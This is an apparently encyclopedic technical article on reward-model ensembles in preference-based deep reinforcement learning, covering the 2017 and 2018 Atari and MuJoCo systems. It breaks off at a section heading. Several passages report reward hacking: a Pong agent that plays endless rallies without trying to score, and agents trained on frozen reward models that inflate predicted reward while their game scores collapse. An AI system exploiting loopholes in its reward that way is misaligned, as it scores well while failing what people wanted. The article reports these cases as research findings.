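# Reward-model ensembles in early deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

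## Learning a reward from comparisons, and what an ensemble adds

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains an agent, such as a game-playing program or a simulated robot, when nobody can write a formula for the behaviour they want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions, to collect more reward. A game's score can serve as the reward, but a task like cleaning a table has no score, and an improvised formula may reward behaviour that nobody intended. People can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based methods use these judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good a behaviour is, and the agent then learns using the model's output as its reward.

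Early deep-learning systems of this kind often trained an ensemble, a set of several reward models for the same task. The spread of the models' predictions on one input is called their disagreement. Researchers hoped to use disagreement to find where the reward model lacked data, so that they could ask people more useful questions or keep the agent from relying on a guess, but the results were mixed from the start.

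### The training loop

Much of the later work starts from the design in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), where the reward model is called a "reward predictor". Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the total predicted reward. In the second, the system cuts one- to two-second segments from the recorded behaviour and shows a person two of them as video clips. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declares the two incomparable. Each request for a judgement is a query. The third process uses supervised learning to fit the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far, and the policy continues training against the updated model. People have to answer queries throughout training because an improving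 policy reaches situations that no earlier segment contained.

A person cannot reward the agent directly throughout training, because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model supplying the rewards, people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work and would cost 36 US dollars at the minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for the day of computing used in training.

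Labels were therefore the scarce resource, because each one took a person's time while simulated experience was nearly free. But by the same figures, labels already cost about as much as computing, which limited what choosing better questions could save. Christiano and colleagues saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further.

### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison contains no reward values, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. It borrows one from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. That model gives every contestant $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Here the contestants are segments. Let $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ be the predicted reward for the observation and action at step $t$, and let $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t)$ be the total over a segment $\sigma$.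 The total can be negative, so its exponential serves as the strength. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 is then

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives the right-hand form, which depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often the stronger one wins. Because only differences matter, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change any prediction for segments of equal length. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, so the system has to normalise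 the reward.

Training then looks for the reward function whose predicted probabilities best match the answers. For each comparison, write $\hat P$ for the predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1, and $w$ for the share of the label that goes to segment 1: 1 if the person chose it, 0 if they chose segment 2, and 0.5 for a tie. The system discards incomparable pairs. Over the database $\mathcal D$ of comparisons, the cross-entropy loss is

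$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{\mathcal D}\big[w\log\hat P+(1-w)\log(1-\hat P)\big].$$

Suppose the model gives segment 1 a 0.95 probability of being preferred. The pair adds about 0.05 to the loss if the person agrees, and about 3 if the person prefers segment 2. If the person marks a tie, the loss is lowest when the two predicted totals are equal. Each comparison therefore pushes one segment's predicted total up relative to the other's, and the network has to infer which moments within the segments led to the preference.

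### Why one network gives no warning

A reward model outputs a number for any input, but the loss constrains that number only on the segments that people compared. Everywhere else the model is extrapolating, and its output doesn't indicate this. The preference probability doesn't indicate it either, because it depends only on the difference between two predicted totals. Two extrapolated totals that happen to differ by 3 produce a probability of 0.95, which looks confident. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's dissertation on choosing queries, warns that probabilities output by a network do not accurately reflect uncertainty. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025), a position paper, argues more broadly that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance.

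An ensemble provides several networks whose predictions can be compared. Each network starts from random weights, and the loss has many local minima, so different starting points lead to different final weights that fit the same data about equally well. The labels constrain the networks' outputs only near the training data, and each network extrapolates differently beyond it. Their predictions should therefore agree near the data and diverge farther away.

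Bootstrap resampling is a second source of variation among the members. Each member receives $N$ random draws, with replacement, from a database of $N$ comparisons. The chance that a particular comparison is drawn at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1-1/e$, about 63%, as $N$ grows. Each member therefore misses a little over a third of the data, and different members miss different parts. This makes the members differ when a prediction depends on a handful of comparisons, but has little effect when hundreds of comparisons point the same way.

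Christiano and colleagues used the bootstrap, but Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended against it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained every network on the full dataset and relied on random initialisation and shuffling to make the networks differ, because deep networks usually do better with more data and resampling had worsened their results.

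*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) later also found that, on four image and text classification tasks, most of the disagreement among bootstrapped networks came from training randomness. The part due to resampling the data was only 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to training randomness. This complicates the use of disagreement to choose queries. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data, in which case high disagreement is not only a sign that more labels are needed. None of their tasks involved a reward model, and their theory assumes large datasets and a model able to represent the truth.

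The expected pattern appears in experiments. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, then showed them letters. The networks disagreed more on letters that looked unlike the training images. In a separate test on a one-dimensional curve with 20 training points, using an ensemble improved the uncertainty estimate most in regions far from those points. In the same test, the variance of five networks' point predictions was a worse measure of uncertainty than the estimate from networks trained to predict their own error range. This is a concern for reward models because an ensemble of them uses the same variance to measure uncertainty about the reward itself.

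Low disagreement is evidence that the ensemble members learned the same thing, but what they learned may be wrong. In the digits experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the letter "I", which resembles the digit 1. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so the members were wrong together. Networks with the same architecture can be misled by the same resemblance, and a rater's systematic mistake enters every member's training data. Members that start from the same pretrained network have even more in common.

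### A tie and an unfamiliar segment

Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would have to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because only epistemic uncertainty makes a query worthwhile. More data would remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real ties or from raters who answer inconsistently.

Suppose two segments show a simulated robot walking equally fast and equally upright. People have compared many such pairs and have no preference, so every member of the ensemble predicts a probability of 0.5 that a person would prefer the first segment. In a second pair, one segment shows the robot on its back, pushing itself along with its legs, and nobody has judged anything similar. Half of the members predict a probability near 0 that a person would prefer this segment, and the other half predict one near 1. The average prediction is 0.5 for both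 pairs, but the variance across members is 0 for the tie and about 0.25, its maximum, for the unfamiliar pair. Choosing pairs with high variance therefore avoids wasting labels on ties, which would happen if pairs were chosen because their average was closest to 0.5.

Information theory offers another way to draw the distinction. The entropy $H$ of a prediction between two outcomes runs from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for an even chance. For $M$ members with predictions $P_m$ and average $\bar P$, the measure is

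$$I = H(\bar P)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(P_m).$$

The tie scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the robot on its back scores close to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Clarke works through the same two extremes and treats both this information measure and the standard deviation as acquisition functions, which score how useful it would be to ask about a candidate. The two can rank candidates differently. Jain and Bates show that, for a two-way choice with plenty of data, the information measure is approximately the variance of the prediction divided by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability. The same variance therefore gives a higher score when the true answer is nearly certain, because more data would resolve more uncertainty there.

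In practice, the separation is imperfect. An inconsistent rater leaves contradictory labels in the database, and each bootstrap sample contains a different mixture of them, so the ensemble members differ until there are enough labels for the noise to average out.

### Where the idea came from

Choosing questions by disagreement predates deep learning. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of learners on the same examples and asking next about an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. The reasoning is that a yes-or-no answer gives the most information, exactly one bit, when it cuts the version space in half. The version space is the set of all parameter settings that fit the answers so far. If the committee is large and its members are drawn at random from this set, an even split among them indicates such a cut.

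In their simplest example, a learner has to guess a threshold between 0 and 1 from answers of "higher" or "lower". Ten questions that each halve the range narrow it to 1/1024 of its original width. Random questions increasingly fall outside the remaining interval, where the answer is already certain, so the error shrinks much more slowly, as an inverse power of the number of questions. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) then showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that two committee members are enough for the error to fall exponentially, provided that the information gained per query stays above some positive bound.

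Seung and colleagues assumed noiseless answers and a target that the learner can represent exactly. Human raters make mistakes, and networks trained by gradient descent aren't necessarily random draws from the version space. The 1992 results are a reason to expect disagreement to be useful in deep reward learning, but not a guarantee that it will be.

Twenty years later two groups applied active questioning to behaviour. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed an expert short runs of two policies from the same starting state and asked which was better. They kept a probability distribution over the policy that the expert had in mind. On four benchmark problems, active selection could need substantially fewer queries than choosing uniformly at random from the candidates. The setting favoured an active method because,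 according to Christiano and colleagues, the answers were synthetic and drawn from the same Bayesian model that the learner used.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had an expert rank each new demonstration against the best one so far. Their algorithm considers every linear utility function consistent with past rankings. It aims to pick the new behaviour that maximises the expected utility of whichever of the two the expert prefers. A couple of dozen rankings produced competent policies for a simulated car stuck in a valley and a simulated cancer treatment. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in this line of work as hand-coded, although in *APRIL* a clustering algorithm formed them from the robot's sensor and motor readings. Either way, the reward was a weighted sum of a modest number of features, which makes it feasible to reason about all the functions that fit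 the rankings. This is not feasible for a deep network that takes raw images as input.

*Active Reward Learning* (Daniel and colleagues, 2014), a robotics paper, is a closer precedent. Christiano and colleagues select queries by the estimated uncertainty of the reward function, and they liken this rule to the one in that paper. Deep reward learning still needed a way to estimate that uncertainty for large networks without much computation, and deep ensembles provided one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested five networks as a default. Their ensembles matched or beat more elaborate Bayesian approximations on most of their tests of predictive uncertainty, and required little change to ordinary training code.

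### Four uses for an ensemble

Once a system has several reward models, its designers can put them to work in four ways.

- They can average the members' predictions and train the policy on the mean. Each member needs normalising first, because comparisons leave its zero point open. Averaging cancels errors that differ between members, and it can help even if disagreement turns out to be a poor guide to uncertainty.
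- They can choose queries by disagreement, sending people the pairs of segments on which the members' predictions vary most. The 2017 system did this as well as averaging. Christiano and colleagues called the variance "a crude approximation" and named the expected value of the information, in the spirit of *APRIL*, as the better criterion.
- They can encourage exploration by adding a bonus for disagreement to the reward. The agent then seeks out behaviour that the reward models cannot yet judge, which gives people something new to label.
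- They can penalise uncertain reward by subtracting the disagreement, or by using the lowest member's prediction. This is a defence against reward hacking, behaviour that scores high on the reward model and low on what people wanted.

A bonus and a penalty based on the same measurement push the agent in opposite directions. The bonus encourages exploration, which makes sense while people can still correct the model, whereas a penalty makes sense when the agent has to act on the model as it is.

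## Atari and MuJoCo, 2017: three reward models choose the questions

The 2017 system rewarded the agent with the average of three reward models' predictions and used their disagreement to choose which pairs of segments people compared. Christiano and colleagues showed that the whole system could learn robot locomotion and Atari games from 30 minutes to five hours of human judgement per task. It is much less clear whether choosing pairs by disagreement helped, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

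### The tasks and the flow of labels

Eight of the tasks were robotics problems in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They included making a hopper, a walker and a swimmer move to the right, and bringing a robot arm to a target. The other seven were Atari games, among them Pong, Breakout and the driving game Enduro. All fifteen tasks have a known reward, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also kept episodes from ending early, because ending an episode whenever the robot falls over would reveal that falling is bad.

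The system's three processes (acting, comparing and fitting) run asynchronously, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and had worked with changing rewards before. They used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, which can leave too little exploration when the reward shifts, so they adjusted a bonus that encourages varied actions.

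Queries were most frequent at the start. On the robotics tasks, 175 of the 700 comparisons showed segments from a randomly initialised policy, as did the first 500 comparisons on Atari. The Atari reward models were trained for 200 passes over their data before the agent began to learn, because an agent that trains on an untrained reward model may settle irreversibly on a bad policy. The query rate then fell over time. On Atari, the rate after $T$ frames was roughly proportional to $5\times10^6/(T+5\times10^6)$, so it fell to half its starting value after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. This schedule provides a usable reward model early and leaves some labels for new situations that the agent reaches later.

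The schedule also limits what disagreement can contribute. Before the reward models have trained on any labels, they disagree only because their starting weights are random, so their disagreement can't identify useful questions. On Atari, its contribution was also limited later in training, because the reward models trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels kept enough influence as the database grew. In a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 had dropped out by the end.

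### Combining three reward models into one reward

Each reward model is a small network. The robotics version has two layers of 64 units. The Atari version passes four consecutive frames through four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images, and then through a layer of 64 units.

Each member trains on its own bootstrap sample, which contains about 63% of the distinct comparisons. The three samples together contain about 95%, because the chance that a particular comparison is missing from all three is roughly $(1/e)^3$, or 5%. Any two members share about 40% of the comparisons.

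Each member also has a validation set of comparisons it doesn't train on, a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the data. A bootstrap sample leaves out the same fraction on average, so the omitted comparisons probably served as the validation set, although Christiano and colleagues don't say so. To help control overfitting, the training procedure penalises large network weights and adjusts the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising its comparisons, while a ratio near 1 suggests that the penalty is too strong for the network to fit them.

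The loss also allows for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which turns a predicted preference probability $P$ into $0.9P+0.05$. Predictions stay between 0.05 and 0.95, so one mistaken label can add at most about 3 to the loss. Under the plain Bradley-Terry rule, a label that contradicts a predicted lead of 10 would add about 10, and a few such labels could distort the whole reward model.

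The system then normalises each member and takes the average:

$$\hat r(o,a)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\frac{\hat r_m(o,a)-\bar r_m}{s_m},$$

where $\bar r_m$ and $s_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of member $m$'s predictions. The final scale is a matter of convenience. Christiano and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari, where the smaller value let them keep the agent's usual settings.

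Suppose that, at one moment in a game, the first member outputs 12, and its predictions have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Its normalised output is +1. The second outputs 0.3, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its normalised output is −1. The third outputs its mean, which normalises to 0. The average of the three normalised outputs is 0. The first member would have dominated an average of the raw outputs because its outputs are on a larger scale.

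The agent would receive the same reward of 0 if all three members had given 0. The design includes no bonus or penalty for uncertain behaviour, so disagreement affects the agent only through the choice of queries.

### The selection rule

The system chooses queries in four steps:

1. It draws random pairs of segments from the agent's latest behaviour, ten times as many pairs as it will show to people.
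2. Each of the three reward models predicts which segment in each pair a person would prefer.
3. The system computes the variance of the three predictions for each pair.
4. People receive the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance.

To gather 5,000 labels this way, the system has to score 50,000 pairs. This requires only predictions from networks that it has already trained.

For example, the three reward models might predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the first segment in a candidate pair. The mean is 0.5, the squared distances from it are 0.16, 0 and 0.16, and the variance is their average, 0.107. For a second pair, all three models predict 0.5, so the variance is 0. For a third, they predict 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the variance is 0.0017. If there is room for only one query, the system asks about the first pair because it has the highest variance.

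The rule skips the pair at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, even though every member assigns equal probability to both answers. Either answer fits all three members equally well, so it can't show which of them is closer to the truth. For the pair at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a preference for the first segment is nine times as probable under the first member as under the third. That answer is strong evidence for the first member's reward function over the third's, and training on it will change some members much more than others.

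The rule can fail when all the members predict 0.5 because they lack information. A network that has learned nothing relevant to two segments may give them similar totals, and if all three networks do this, the variance is close to 0. An unfamiliar pair then looks the same as a real tie. The penalty on large weights may make this more likely, because it shrinks differences that the labels don't support.

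The wording of the rule also leaves open what the variance is taken over. Christiano and colleagues write that each reward model predicts "which segment will be preferred", which could mean a probability or a plain choice of one segment. Clarke takes it to mean probabilities, as in the example above. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) takes it to mean choices. If a fraction $p$ of the members choose the first segment, the variance is then $p(1-p)$. The two readings can rank the same pairs quite differently:

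| Predicted probabilities | Variance of the probabilities | Variance of the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.222 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.222 |

With three members, the variance of the choices is 0 when all three choose the same segment and 0.222 when one differs from the other two, so it can't rank the pairs on which the members split against each other. The near tie in the last row also gets the highest score, even though the members' predictions barely differ. A system that used choices would lose much of the protection against ties that makes disagreement attractive.

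### Results with human and synthetic feedback

Christiano and colleagues tested the complete system with human and synthetic feedback. For the human feedback, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared segments. For the synthetic feedback, used in separate runs, a program always chose the segment with the higher true reward. As a benchmark, the researchers trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents on the true reward.

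On the robotics tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched the benchmark on every task, although it was less stable than training with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a walking robot, where they did significantly better. The instructions for Ant asked people to prioritize standing upright, which taught walking better than a similar bonus in the hand-written reward. Each synthetic curve averages five runs, but each human curve is a single run, and one author supplied the human labels for two of the eight tasks. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

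Doubling the synthetic labels to 1,400 produced agents slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is better shaped, meaning it also rewards behaviour that usually leads to high reward later. One NIPS 2017 reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying, having expected synthetic comparisons to do strictly worse because they contain only part of the information in the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also mention changes in the scale of the reward and the bonus for varied actions as possible causes in the conference version of the paper. If these details can move a score past the true-reward benchmark, they can also affect comparisons between versions of the system.

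The Atari games were harder. The human runs used 5,500 labels, again with one run per game, and the synthetic curves average three runs.

- On BeamRider and Pong, synthetic labels matched or came close to the benchmark with only 3,300 labels.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels got near the benchmark eventually, but learning was slower.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout, synthetic labels never reached the benchmark, though the agents improved substantially.
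- On Enduro, agents that explore at random seldom pass another car, so both the true reward and synthetic labels taught them little. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels beat the benchmark.

On most games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the agent trained with human labels failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the general shortfall may be due to mistakes by raters, inconsistency between raters, or uneven labelling speed, which can concentrate labels on a narrow range of situations.

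The system also learned behaviours that had no existing reward function. With the same settings and feedback from the authors, a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries in less than an hour. Another learned to run on one leg from 800 queries, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The method was designed for cases like these, and the results show that it works as a whole. Christiano and colleagues did not train a version without the ensemble on these behaviours, so the results don't show whether the ensemble helped.

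### Removing selection, then the ensemble

Evidence about the ensemble comes from two ablations, experiments that remove one component and retrain the system. "Random queries" keeps all three reward models and their average but picks pairs uniformly at random. "No ensemble" uses a single reward model and also picks pairs at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one model.

The full system and "random queries" differ only in how they select queries, so comparing them isolates the effect of selection. Comparing "random queries" with "no ensemble" isolates the effect of averaging three models. Comparing the full system with "no ensemble" would mix the two effects, and a gain from averaging could look like a gain from asking better questions.

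Testing the ensemble against a single reward model doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Three networks have three times as many parameters as one, so part of any gain could come from size. A single larger network would have been a useful control. Christiano and colleagues also don't specify whether the single model trained on a bootstrap sample. If it did, it missed over a third of the preference comparisons, while the three ensemble members together missed about 5%.

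All the ablations used synthetic labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. Christiano and colleagues plotted learning curves for every task but did not say in the text which tasks the selection rule helped or hurt. They wrote of the rule that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". Clarke describes the curves as showing an improvement over random selection on some tasks, no significant difference on others, and worse performance on the rest. Christiano and colleagues say even less about averaging. They list the ensemble among the changes that early experiments found helpful, and say nothing further about it when they discuss the ablations.

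The ablations used synthetic labels from a program that always follows the true reward and never gives contradictory labels, so inconsistent raters can't explain why query selection failed on some tasks. With real people, inconsistent labels could make query selection perform better or worse than the ablations suggest.

The small number of runs is a more serious limitation. Each robotics curve averages five runs and each Atari curve averages three. If single runs of a task vary with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$, or about $0.63s$ for five runs and $0.82s$ for three. By the rule of thumb of two standard errors, a difference would have to exceed $1.3s$ on a robotics task or $1.6s$ on a game to stand out from chance. A selection rule with no effect would still appear to help on about half of the fifteen tasks and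 hurt on the rest.

Results can vary widely between runs even on easy problems. When Clarke trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, a much simpler task than any Atari game, he averaged 40 runs to reduce the initially high standard error. The 2017 ablations therefore can't establish that active selection hurts performance on any particular game or robot task. But they also give little reason to believe that it helps in general, and it has to beat random selection to justify its added complexity.

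Other ablations, which changed the form of the question rather than the choice of which pair to ask about, had a clearer effect on learning. On the robotics tasks, training the reward model on comparisons worked much better than training it to predict the true total reward of each segment, probably because the scale of the rewards varies so much. With single frames instead of segments, the system would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand a very short clip, whereas for longer clips the time grew roughly in line with the length. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose about the shortest length at which rating time began to grow this way.

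### Why the rule is crude

Variance measures how much the members disagree about an answer. The expected value of information, the criterion that Christiano and colleagues would ideally have used, measures how much better the agent would perform once it had the answer. In general form, for a query $q$ with possible answers $a$,

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q)=\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,V(\mathcal D\cup\{(q,a)\})-V(\mathcal D),$$

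where $V(\mathcal D)$ is the true reward to expect from the best policy that the system can find with the comparisons in $\mathcal D$.

Suppose a walking robot has stopped falling over, and the three reward models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair that shows two different falls. The variance is 0.107, but the answer has no value if the robot will avoid both falls anyway. For a second pair, which compares short steps with long strides, the models predict 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, a variance of only 0.0067. Suppose strides have a 60% chance of being better, and the better gait is worth 10 points more than the other. Without asking, the system should choose strides and can expect 6 of those 10 points. If the person's answer shows which gait is better, the system gets all 10, so the query is worth 4 points. The variance rule would still choose the two falls, because their variance is 16 times higher.

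Calculating this value exactly for a deep network would take far too long. For each candidate pair and each possible answer, the system would have to retrain the reward models and then the agent. With 50,000 candidates, two answers each and about a day per Atari agent, this would take 100,000 days of computing. Akrour and colleagues could use a related criterion in *APRIL* because their reward functions were far simpler. Christiano and colleagues left a practical version for deep networks to future work.

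Clarke points out further weaknesses in the 2017 procedure. It chooses many pairs at once. If the reward models disagree about one unusual segment, several pairs that contain it can all rank near the top, and after the first answer the others add little. In Clarke's pole-balancing experiments, agents needed fewer labels when the system chose one pair at a time than when it chose ten together, though the one-at-a-time result rests on only six runs. The procedure also scores each pair separately, which ignores what the system can deduce from chains of comparisons. If a person has preferred segment A to B, then learning that they prefer B to C also reveals that they prefer A to C, but the variance of the predictions for B and C doesn't reflect that extra benefit.

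The pool of candidates may also be too small. A thousand segments form 499,500 possible pairs, but the system scores only ten pairs for each query. If one pair in a thousand shows something important, a random draw of 100 candidates has less than a 10% chance of including one. The ensemble can't select a pair that the draw missed, so selection helps least when useful behaviour is rare.

Selection may also distort the data. Christiano and colleagues suspected that labels concentrated on a narrow range of situations had hurt some of the human runs. Choosing the highest variance could have a similar effect, because the segments on which the reward models disagree most may be unrepresentative of the agent's ordinary behaviour. Random selection follows the agent's recent behaviour more closely, and the reward model has to be accurate on that behaviour for training to go well.

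### Endless rallies in Pong

The most striking failure occurred in an ablation that gathered all the labels at the start of training, so the reward model had to evaluate an improving agent using only labels of early behaviour. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

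Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the change in the situations the agent visits. A reward model trained on early segments captures only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises this part can behave in unwanted ways. A plausible explanation for Pong is that an agent early in training loses many points and wins few, so the early comparisons show that missing the ball is bad but contain little information about scoring. A reward model that only penalises misses would give an endless rally the highest possible reward. This is an early example of reward hacking with a reward learned from comparisons.

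This version differed from the full system only in the timing of its queries, so it apparently still had three reward models, and averaging them did not prevent the failure. If hardly any comparisons show a point being scored, all three models lack the same information, and so does their average. Disagreement among the models couldn't correct the problem either, because the system made no further queries and its reward contained no penalty for uncertainty. The full system keeps making queries throughout training, so it could show people segments from the rallies and learn that winning a point is better.

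### What better selection could save

The estimated cost for Atari was 61 dollars, which covered 5,000 labels and the rental of a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card. If query selection had halved the number of labels without any loss of performance, it would have saved 18 dollars, or 30% of the total. The 2017 ablations show no consistent saving of that size. Selection could save more money if the raters were experts or if each judgement took minutes. The system that followed in 2018 dropped the ensemble and chose its queries at random.

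## Disagreement against random choice: Atari in 2018 and later control benchmarks

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) built directly on the 2017 system and shared several of its authors. Ibarz and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have chosen clips by uncertainty instead of at random, but that the 2017 ensemble's estimates "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed updates to the reward model. In later experiments, selecting by disagreement beat random selection on some control tasks but made no difference on others.

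### Why the 2018 system used one reward model

The 2018 agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert playing each of nine Atari games, then improved by reinforcement learning on a reward model trained on comparisons. Six of the games came from the 2017 work. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard because an agent that acts at random rarely reaches any reward. The full schedule used 6,800 labels, 500 of them before main training began, and reduced schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most labels were synthetic, and each setup with synthetic labels ran three times.

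When an agent explores badly, its clips all look alike, so people can convey little by comparing them, however carefully the system picks the pairs. Demonstrations reduced this problem by taking the agent to more varied situations, and they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games.

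The complaint about slow updates matters because the policy and the reward model trained in turns. The agent took 100,000 steps while the reward model stayed fixed, and then the reward model trained on 6,250 batches of 16 comparisons. A full run repeated this cycle 500 times. In the runs with human raters, new labels arrived about every six hours, or every 12 cycles, so a cycle took about half an hour and a full run about ten days. Training three reward models takes three times as long per cycle, unless they train in parallel on extra hardware. The run then takes longer or, if the designers schedule fewer updates, the agent spends more time learning from a reward that doesn't reflect the latest labels. The agent also recomputed rewards whenever it revisited stored experience, about eight times per step or 400 million times per run, and an ensemble of three would triple that work.

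Ibarz and colleagues give no table or learning curve to support their remark about the ensemble, and their appendix of unsuccessful ideas describes seven others but not this one. Without the number of games, runs and labels, readers can't tell whether the ensemble gave no benefit or one too small to detect. Comparing their scores with the 2017 scores doesn't answer this, because the two systems used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Without demonstrations, the 2018 system scored about 3,000 on BeamRider, where the 2017 system scored about 10,000, but it scored 1,600 on Enduro, where the 2017 system scored 0. Ibarz and colleagues attribute these differences to the algorithms.

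In a separate test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. No new agent did significantly better than the original training, and on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the reward model. Persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen models, much as the endless rallies in Pong appeared when labelling stopped early. The test included no ensemble, so it doesn't show whether averaging several models would have prevented this.

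### Tasks that are too easy, and rewards that are too rare

Clarke tested seven possible causes of the mixed results of 2017. The reward model was an ensemble of five networks that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A program supplied the labels, and the agent restarted from scratch after each round, so outdated rewards could not have harmed it. Clarke counted the labels needed to solve each task.

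Clarke compared four acquisition functions with random selection on the pole-balancing task, using 20 runs of each, and none differed significantly from random. Replacing the ensemble with dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by switching off different units at random, made no difference. Retraining the reward model from scratch after each batch of labels reduced the number of labels needed, but it helped random selection as well.

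Poor uncertainty estimates could have explained the result, so Clarke designed a task on which good estimates should matter. In each round, the system chose from 50 candidate pairs plus 50 copies of one of them. Random selection wasted about half its queries on the duplicated pair and needed many more labels than before. Selection by the information measure was not significantly harmed, because once the system has asked about a pair, its copies should score low. The estimates were therefore good enough to avoid obvious repetition, but they still looked unreliable. The average information score was higher in the pool with the copies (0.16 compared with 0.06), whereas Clarke had expected it to be lower.

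Clarke's remaining explanation was that balancing a pole is so easy that the task is solved before the ensemble has been trained on enough comparisons to identify useful ones. About 30 labels were enough to solve it, whereas in earlier work on image classification, uncertainty-based selection had shown no advantage over random selection before about 50 labels.

On a harder task, selection by standard deviation or by the information measure did need fewer labels than random selection. The agent had to reach a goal next to a cell of lava in a grid of 16 cells. When it moved at random, about 95% of its clips earned nothing, 1% earned a positive reward and 4% a negative one. Two random clips both earn nothing about 90% of the time ($0.95^2$), so only one random query in ten contains any information about the goal or the lava. A pool of 100 candidates would contain about ten informative pairs,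 and a perfect selection rule could choose all ten of its queries from them.

Clarke also ran random selection with the ensemble on this task, and it needed more labels than random selection with a single reward model, so averaging doesn't explain the gain from selecting by disagreement. But the experiment used only three random seeds, and Clarke had shortened the clips to a single step after realising that this step held most of the information. In a version of the grid without lava, where 17% of random clips reached the goal, selecting by disagreement did no better than random choice in the single run that Clarke reports.

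These results suggest that disagreement helps in a middle range of tasks, which require enough labels for the ensemble to become informative but still let the agent produce revealing behaviour often enough for some of it to enter the candidate pool. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many random pairs were ties because neither clip earned any reward, which should leave room for a better selection rule. But without demonstrations the agents made no progress on either game, so there were no clips of progress for such a rule to pick.

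### Choosing from a fixed set of recordings

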